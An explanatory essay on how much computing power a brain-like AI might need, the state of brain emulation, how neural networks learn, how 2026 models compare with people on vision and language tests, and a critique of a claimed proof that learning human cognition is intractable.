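The range could be too low for several reasons. Neurons may fire more often than he assumes, or the exact timing of spikes may matter more. One group of researchers trained an artificial network to closely imitate a single neuron, and modelling every neuron in the brain this way might need about 10^21 FLOP/s. The range also depends on the computer doing work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not there are any spikes.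 Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing only when spikes occur can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though by less in dense networks that fire a lot.

The figure could also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. The brain also had to fit in a skull and run on food, and it evolved through changes to existing designs, with no chance to start again. Carlsmith finds these reasons for a lower figure stronger than the reasons for a higher one, but he notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

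### Checking the sum

Another way to estimate the requirement, called the functional method, is to find how much computing power a machine needs for a task and scale up according to the fraction of the brain that people use for it. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies photographs, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose that matching their accuracy would take a hundred times as much, and that people use 1 per cent of the visual cortex for the task, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs to this calculation "very made-up", and other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Scaling up from networks that predict the output of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the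 back of the eye, gives much higher estimates, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

The limit method uses physics to estimate a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with the same power could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits. This ceiling is not certain, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP, and a computer can in theory do a great deal of computation while erasing very little. Lastly, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It has produced estimates from below 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, none of which Carlsmith vetted.

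Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. The four methods roughly agree, which is some evidence, but less than four independent measurements would provide, because they all depend on the same poor understanding of what neurons compute.

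### What present machines provide

In 2024 xAI built a data centre called Colossus with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical peak at over 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip. A single chip therefore has roughly the arithmetic speed Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, and a hundred chips reach the top of his mechanistic range. Only a requirement near 10^21 would exceed Colossus's peak. The comparison is conservative for 2026, because Nvidia now sells faster chips and companies have built larger data centres.

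A brain-like program would also need memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a more recent chip than the H100, holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take about 350 to 3,500 chips. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in a large brain simulation, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. A program that used a different method from the brain's might need much less memory, as well as less arithmetic.

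Data also has to reach the processor in time, or the processor sits idle. Peak arithmetic speed has tripled about every two years, but the speed of moving data to and from memory has grown only 1.6-fold in the same period, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years at those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 59,000-fold, memory speed 110-fold and link speed 29-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

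A cluster with enough memory for one brain-sized network would have more processing power than it needs to run a single copy. In the online discussion of *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its writer suggests that about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 simulated individuals at once if they all shared one network. Each individual would use about a kilowatt, or fifty times the brain's 20 watts. That is expensive but not prohibitive, and the writer thinks the obstacle is that people don't know the right algorithms.

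### Running a mind and training one

All the figures so far are for running a finished system. Training takes far more computation, because it means running the system over and over while adjusting its weights. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo, trained by playing about 5 million games against itself.

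If the brain is equivalent to a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's total over thirty years (about 950 million seconds) is about 10^24 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much, to train its language model Grok 4. This was the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. If the brain's equivalent were 10^17 FLOP/s instead, the person's total would be 10^26 FLOP, still less than Grok 4's. At 10^21 FLOP/s, it would be 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's.

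If the figure of 10^15 is anywhere near right, a shortage of arithmetic cannot by itself explain why the largest models fail to learn something that people learn. This does not mean that Grok 4 has learned as much as 500 people, because the result of training also depends on the learning method and the data. People learn by acting and seeing what happens, while a language model learns first from text that others have written.

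A person's thirty years also build on what evolution supplied, including the layout of the brain and its ways of learning. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to reproduce all that by simulating evolution. They started with the world's 10^19 insects and generously gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to include all other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so replaying their history in one year would require simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed.

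Simulating a neuron takes between about 1 FLOP/s, in models that lump many neurons together, and about 10^10 FLOP/s, in very detailed ones. Shulman and Bostrom give the total as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, though multiplying their inputs gives about 10^34 at the low end. Even 10^31 is about a hundred billion times the peak speed of Colossus. In 2012 they judged that another century of improvement at the usual rate would not close the gap.

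Engineers could certainly do better than blind evolution. They would not have to reinvent digestion or immune systems, they could avoid mutations that always kill, and they could select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that these shortcuts might reduce the computing power needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they know of no good way to tell which. Simulating a realistic world for the creatures to live in would take more computing power, although a simpler world designed to reward reasoning might work better. And if intelligence evolved on Earth only by extraordinary luck, one replay would probably not be enough. The estimate is therefore of little use for predicting how much computing power AI will need, except that it shows nobody has enough to copy evolution in the most straightforward way.

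The more of the mind that is inborn, the more of evolution's work engineers would have to replace. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) noted that reaching human-level AI with neural networks might be unexpectedly hard if every mental function relied on its own complicated inborn circuitry, but he thought the evidence from neuroscience was against this.

### Where brain emulation stands

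Copying an adult brain would avoid the computation needed for training as well as for evolution. It would require a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows Zanichelli and colleagues' findings for five species, with neuron counts from a companion page, *Research Report* (2025).

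| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about ten complete maps | some behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | control of eye position, responses to moving scenery |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
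| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | trial runs at human scale with simplified neurons |

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fruit fly's connectome, or wiring map, into a working model in which each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding. So the wiring map and very crude neurons were enough to predict some of what a real brain does.

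In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a simulated fly body that walks, eats and grooms itself. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains the connection. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as touching food into electric currents in the matching sensory neurons and lets the activity spread through the network. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons, which set the fly's turning and forward speed and extend its mouthparts. Because these commands are so simple, the body's software must do much of the work of coordinating six legs. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that outsiders could not check the result at first, because Eon had not released the part that joins brain to body.

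Later in 2026, the release of the male fly's connectome led hobbyists to publish videos of virtual flies playing video games. The connectome has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind the videos and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations he could trace did not run all the way from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

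For a mammal, the main thing missing is data, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since made correction much cheaper, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years therefore looks very optimistic.

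A map of which neurons connect would not be enough either, because it reveals little about how strongly they affect each other or which chemicals they use. To find that out, researchers have to record and stimulate living neurons, and in mice they can record only about 1 per cent of the brain at once. Computing power is further ahead. One team has simulated a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and a team member told GEN this was "only the first step". Another used 14,000 graphics chips to run a simplified model at human scale.

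Most of these models also leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Zanichelli and colleagues left these changes out of their own hardware estimates and note that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. Such an emulation might still recall memories the person already had.

### The hardware forecasts

People were using estimates like Carlsmith's to predict when AI would arrive long before 2020. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10^17 operations per second. His lower figure, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had scaled up from the retina. Bostrom assumed that computers would double in speed every 12 to 18 months, and so expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. According to Dettmers (2015), Ray Kurzweil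 expected computers to match the brain's computing power by 2020 and human intelligence by about 2030.

The hardware predictions held up well. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 in 2020. Bostrom assumed a neuron firing rate at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's, but his total still falls within Carlsmith's range because he allowed so little computation for each signal. He wrongly expected memory to be less of a problem than speed.

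Estimates of the brain's computing power turned out to be a poor guide to when machines would match its abilities. The best computer of 2012 was a hundred times faster than Moravec's estimate required, yet nobody had software that could do most of what people do. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom all knew that software was a separate problem, and they were right that fast hardware would help to solve it. Dettmers observes that good ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on the computers of the time but led to rapid progress once researchers could run them on graphics chips. Backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, benefited most, which Bostrom did not foresee. He wrote that it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Developers have since used it to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

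## How do machines learn to recognise patterns?

In AI's first few decades, many leading researchers did not expect to need anything like backpropagation, which fits a network's weights to examples. They practised symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules in symbols with fixed meanings, such as BUS or WHEEL, and the machine combines the symbols step by step. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reduced the theory behind this work to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes their definitions of both terms. "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a machine of this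 kind, and "sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough machine of this kind to show general intelligence.

Symbolic programs did well at logic, algebra and geometry, where the problems already come in symbols. A photograph reaches the computer as a grid of numbers for the brightness of each point, or pixel, and somebody has to write rules that turn those numbers into symbols such as WHEEL. Even when the program has the symbols, the rules that use them break down. Suppose a programmer defines a bus as a long vehicle with a row of windows along its side. This rule fails for a bus seen from the front, so the programmer adds an exception, then others for heavy rain and for a bus half hidden by a lorry. A rule about everyday life needs more exceptions than anyone can list, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. Machine learning avoids this problem by having people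 supply examples with the right answers, while the machine adjusts its weights until its own answers match.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

The usual way to adjust the weights is gradient descent, which works the same with one weight as with a trillion. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a single weight w. Suppose x is 2, the right output is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.

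The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as w increases. Here it is 2 × (output − target) × x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. Because it is negative, raising w will lower the error. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03, and further steps bring w closer to 3. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8 and raise the error to about 31, and each later step would overshoot by more.

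Training a large network requires a gradient for every weight. Backpropagation computes them all by working backwards from the error, which takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. An engineer could also find them by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but with a hundred billion weights that would take a hundred billion runs for one training step.

Suppose a first weight of 1 turns the input 2 into an intermediate value of 2, and a second weight of 2 turns that into an output of 4. The target is still 6, so the gradient of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4. The second weight multiplies an intermediate value of 2, so its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. The intermediate value reaches the output through a weight of 2, so its gradient is also −4 × 2 = −8. The first weight multiplies an input of 2, so its gradient is −8 × 2 = −16. With a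 step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.16 and 2.08, and the error falls from 4 to about 1.4. In a deeper network, the same multiplication continues back through every layer.

Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to a single one, so engineers put a simple nonlinear operation between layers, such as replacing every negative number with 0. A unit in the network then responds only when its inputs fit its weights well enough, and units in the next layer can respond to combinations of those responses. In networks that classify photographs, the early layers usually learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to corners and textures, and the last ones to things like wheels and faces. The network learns to detect wheels without anyone programming it to, because weights that detect wheels reduce the error.

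### Convolution and attention

A convolutional network is designed around the fact that an object such as a wheel looks much the same anywhere in a picture. It slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. If each row of the grid is −1, 0, 1, the result is 0 on a patch of even brightness and large where a dark area on the left meets a bright one on the right, so the grid detects vertical edges. With one output per pixel, a layer that linked every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture to every output would have about 2.5 billion weights instead of nine. Convolution is an example of an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some explanations of its data over others. A good bias reduces the amount of data a network needs, in this case because it does not have to learn separately what a wheel looks like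 in each position.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per picture, it missed the right category about 15 per cent of the time, while the best rival, which relied on hand-designed features, missed it about 26 per cent of the time. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. By 2015 the best networks had a lower error rate on this test than one trained person, who was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

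Convolution combines neighbours, but in language the words that affect each other's meaning may be far apart. The transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, uses attention instead. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. It then uses learned weights to compute three more lists from each one, called the query, the key and the value. To score one token's query against another's key, it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products.

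In "The bus left the depot because it was late", suppose "it" scores 2 with "bus" and 0 with "depot", and ignore the other words. The network turns scores into shares by raising the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. "Bus" gets 88 per cent and "depot" 12 per cent, so the updated numbers for "it" come mostly from the value of "bus". If the sentence had ended "it was closing", a well-trained network would have given "depot" the larger share. Attention can link any two tokens, in proportions that depend on the content. However, the network has to compare every token with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for a thousand tokens. Attention also has less built-in bias than convolution, so a transformer usually needs more data to learn the same thing about pictures.

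Transformers can process pictures if engineers cut each picture into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Most multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, work this way.

### How present models compare with people

The best models now score so well on many older visual tests that researchers have looked for tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 questions on early visual skills, starting from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include finding two identical figures, following a line through a tangle and imagining a solid shape from another side. Adults got 94.1 per cent right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 per cent and was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI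 models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, no model got more than 20.5 per cent at counting three-dimensional blocks, where people got 100 per cent.

Some of this deficit comes from how the picture is presented to the model. *ResVision* (2026) tested a later model, Kimi K3, which scored about 55 per cent on BabyVision when it received the questions directly. It scored 80 to 82 per cent with a method that resizes the picture and inspects parts of it in context. That is still more than ten points below adults, and BabyVision had been public for months, so later models may have trained on similar puzzles. But the same model gained about 25 points with the new method, so its direct score greatly understated what it could do.

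People solve many visual problems by looking back and forth, whereas a multimodal model usually encodes the picture once and has to work from that encoding. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, designed a test around this difference. Their programs generated random shapes, paths and arrangements that no short description could capture, and an image generator redrew them as realistic scenes, such as ropes tangled on driftwood. The test had 17 kinds of task, with five pictures each. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent and got nothing right on 11 kinds of task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Longer reasoning barely helped. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code did better, at 24.7 to 50.6 per cent, but they often failed to detect when the code had gone wrong.

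*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test of 2,876 questions, each kept only if three people had independently answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored highest with 65.6 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did best at telling similar things apart (83.4 per cent) and worst at counting (27.5 per cent). For one picture with 106 rings of a given colour, its three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

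Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right, which raises the models' scores. But they also removed questions that were already easy for models and let people zoom in on the original pictures, both of which widen the gap between models and people. The scores therefore show where models are weak, but not how often they would go wrong in ordinary use.

Models now do better than people at some kinds of recognition that people find hard. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used 66 real portraits and two artificial versions of each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored above the young adults' average, although their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Current models can probably also recognise a grey shape as a bus, as the commuter does, since this means sorting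 a familiar object into a familiar kind. Relying on them to count the people in a crowded queue would be riskier.

### Why the failures happen

Gradient descent strengthens any feature that lowers the error on the training examples, even if it is not the feature people intended. Suppose every bus in the training pictures is red and no lorry is. A few weights that respond to red are enough to bring the network's outputs close to their targets. Since the gradient is proportional to the remaining difference between output and target, it shrinks almost to zero. The weights then barely change, and the network does not learn to recognise buses by their windows and doors. This is called shortcut learning, and it goes unnoticed until the network is shown a bus of another colour.

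Models can also learn shortcuts from text. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model that relies on the familiar link between "key" and "drawer" may fit many ordinary sentences without learning to track where a key is.

Current models still take shortcuts. One of Su and colleagues' pictures shows the letters "cirto" in a jagged speech bubble, and GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models answered "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. *ResVision* also tests models on altered versions of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg. Kimi K3 scored only about 46 per cent on this test when asked directly. Shortcuts can also inflate scores. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a model could answer 42.9 per cent of the questions in MMMU, a popular college-level test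 with pictures, without seeing the pictures.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so little that people could not tell, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. The attacker runs backpropagation as usual but changes the picture instead of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each one affects an output through a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker shifts each by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the output. Each shift raises the output by only 0.0001, but together they raise it by 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and change the output by about 0.04, which is why ordinary noise does so little harm.

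None of the 2026 tests above includes deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how vulnerable the newest models are to them. But these models still add up very many small effects, and anyone who has a model's weights can still compute which changes to an input would make an error more likely.

The third failure is a loss of accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Training corrects a network's errors only on its examples, so its answers to different kinds of input may be wrong. The one-weight network learned to multiply by 3 from a single example, in which 2 became 6. If the true rule were to add 4, which also turns 2 into 6, the network would answer 30 instead of 14 for an input of 10. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing networks still fell by 11 to 14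 percentage points. Models score high on older tests but do worse on Zhang and colleagues' pictures, which suggests that this problem also persists, although those pictures may be harder for models in other ways.

### A child's words and a model's words

Developers usually train language models on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized data, take 100 million words as typical of human language acquisition. A trillion words is ten thousand times that. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contest's limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In the two English tracks, a model may go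 through its text about ten times.

The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, every entry scored below both Llama and people. The organisers also note that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt seems to depend on circuits that form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than the contest allows.

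The 2026 round shows a similar split. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75 per cent, from the 100-million-word track. Edman and Fraser (2026) later took the lead in the multilingual track, scoring 11 points above the baseline. Their paper, *Qwenfant*, describes a larger model that reads one character at a time and was trained on concise, translated text. In September, Yang and colleagues found that ten entries limited to 10 million words scored 67 to 73 per cent on BLiMP. The same entries scored 36 to 41 per cent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5 per cent. A child-sized amount of text seems to be enough to learn a good deal of grammar, but not yet to learn much about the world the sentences describe.

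Even the grammar results need qualifying. Bazin and colleagues point out that a child hears each remark once, while a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words gets a billion words of practice. The training text also often differs from what a child hears. For example, the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track used no speech addressed to children. Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than judging one on its own, which people can do.

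### Two readings of the gap

One explanation is that the learning algorithms are weaker than the brain's. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly at each step and usually needs many examples, while a child can pick up a word after hearing it once or twice. The BabyLM results also show that the method matters when the data stay the same. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, averaged up to 63.0 on the contest's language tasks, against 55.4 for a standard GPT-2 model trained on the same 100 million words. This modest change raised the score by more than seven points, so researchers probably haven't found the best method yet. Training on text closer to what children hear has had mixed effects, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign of important differences between how models and children compute.

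The other explanation is that children are born with some of what they need and learn from more than words. Noam Chomsky argued that what a child hears fits infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same one, so they must be born with constraints specific to language. Transformers learn much of grammar without such constraints. This doesn't show that children do too, because no model has yet matched them on the same experience. Children also see, touch and take part in what people are talking about. For example, a child can usually see the bus when a parent says "here's the bus".

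Attempts to supply some of this have so far disappointed. In the BabyLM track that adds pictures to the text, no entry beat the baselines in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues also found that learning through feedback from a larger model was less effective than training on text. But captioned photographs provide little of what a child experiences, and the organisers suspect that the image data they provided held the entries back. Children born blind learn to talk without much delay, which suggests that sight is not essential, though they still have touch, hearing and conversation.

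The two explanations overlap because some of what evolution supplied is inductive bias, which an engineer could build into a network and call a better algorithm. Convolution is a small example of such a bias. Better methods have produced clearer gains than pictures or feedback, which slightly favours the first explanation. A fairer test of the second would be to train the same network with and without a child's continuous stream of sights, sounds and results of its own actions, and compare how many words each version needed.

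## Is it provably infeasible to learn human cognition from data?

Both explanations of the gap between children and models leave room for engineers to close it, with a better algorithm or richer data. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that neither would be enough. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they deny that anyone could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. The paper's claim is about how long that search would take, although the trade site Computable reported that van Rooij calls human-level AI "impossible".

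### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with n, the size of the input. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps increases no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and exponential if it increases like 2^n. The times in the table assume 10^15 steps a second, roughly the arithmetic speed of one H100 chip.

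| n | n³ steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a trillionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 1 second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 million years |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^37 years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with exponential growth. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle an n only ten larger in the same time.

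A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a problem is intractable by proving that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. In the problem SAT, for example, the input is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether all the conditions can hold together. Checking one assignment of true and false is quick, but n statements have 2^n possible assignments. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

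### The engineer's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b. She draws the examples from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair, and can draw as many as she has time for. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

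Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when the situations come from D. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the score for guessing at random. If people might do 4 of 16 possible things, for instance, guessing scores 25 per cent. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a score of 25.01 per cent would be enough. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability δ(n) that may be just as small.

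These concessions are deliberate. If Dr. Ingenia cannot meet such a low standard with perfect data, a real engineer using text scraped from the internet should have no hope of meeting a higher one.

### The proof

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. The input is a way of drawing pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. We know in advance that one of two cases holds:

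1. Some efficient program of size k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of size k or less predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The margin in the second case is negligible. With δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, it is 1/2^100. Anyone who had the perfect program could easily tell perfect prediction from coin-tossing, but without it there are about 2^k programs to search. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

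Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. This kind of argument is called a reduction, and it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and give M the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
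4. Repeat this many times, though only a polynomial number, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

When a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a small probability of finding a program that beats chance. If that probability were 1 per cent, a thousand runs would all fail only about once in 23,000 attempts. When no program beats chance, M cannot produce one. The procedure is therefore almost always right, and it is fast. If no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, then M cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

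They conclude from it that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human until someone tests it properly. They apply this to single capacities such as perception, reasoning and planning as well as to whole minds. They also argue that engineers couldn't train systems on each capacity separately and then combine them, since that would be a fast way to learn the whole. If they are right, machine learning can't produce a human form of at least some of the commuter's five capacities.

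### Whose behaviour is it?

The problem is in step 2, where D changes meaning, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). D is first the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the reduction it is any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from the samples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Step 5 would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

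The proof works if M has to learn from every such distribution, and Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix as requiring M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". But then AI-by-Learning is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some of these functions cannot feasibly be learned, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

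Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out learning tasks that we know can be learned. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so we could replace human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet and "prove" that learning to classify them is intractable, although engineers built networks that learned to do so in 2012. Someone could object that these networks handle only pictures of a limited size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as n grows. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. A program can tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, just by adding up the pixel values, however many there are, yet the argument would imply that learning to do this is intractable too.

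The argument fails because a hard class of problems can contain easy members. SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold, is NP-hard, but the special case called 2-SAT, in which each condition mentions only two statements, is tractable. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a computer can follow such forced consequences from one condition to the next. The conditions cannot all hold if, for some statement A, assuming A leads to not-A and assuming not-A leads back to A. Otherwise they can. With three statements in a condition, ruling one out still leaves a choice between two, and the choices multiply. Showing that a particular list of conditions is hard to satisfy therefore requires examining that list, because the hardness of SAT in general is not enough.

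The same limit applies to much of learning theory. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the classical framework for asking what can be learned. *A Theory of Universal Learning* points out that the framework's standard form bounds a learner's error only for the worst distribution, and that the error may fall much faster on a particular distribution.

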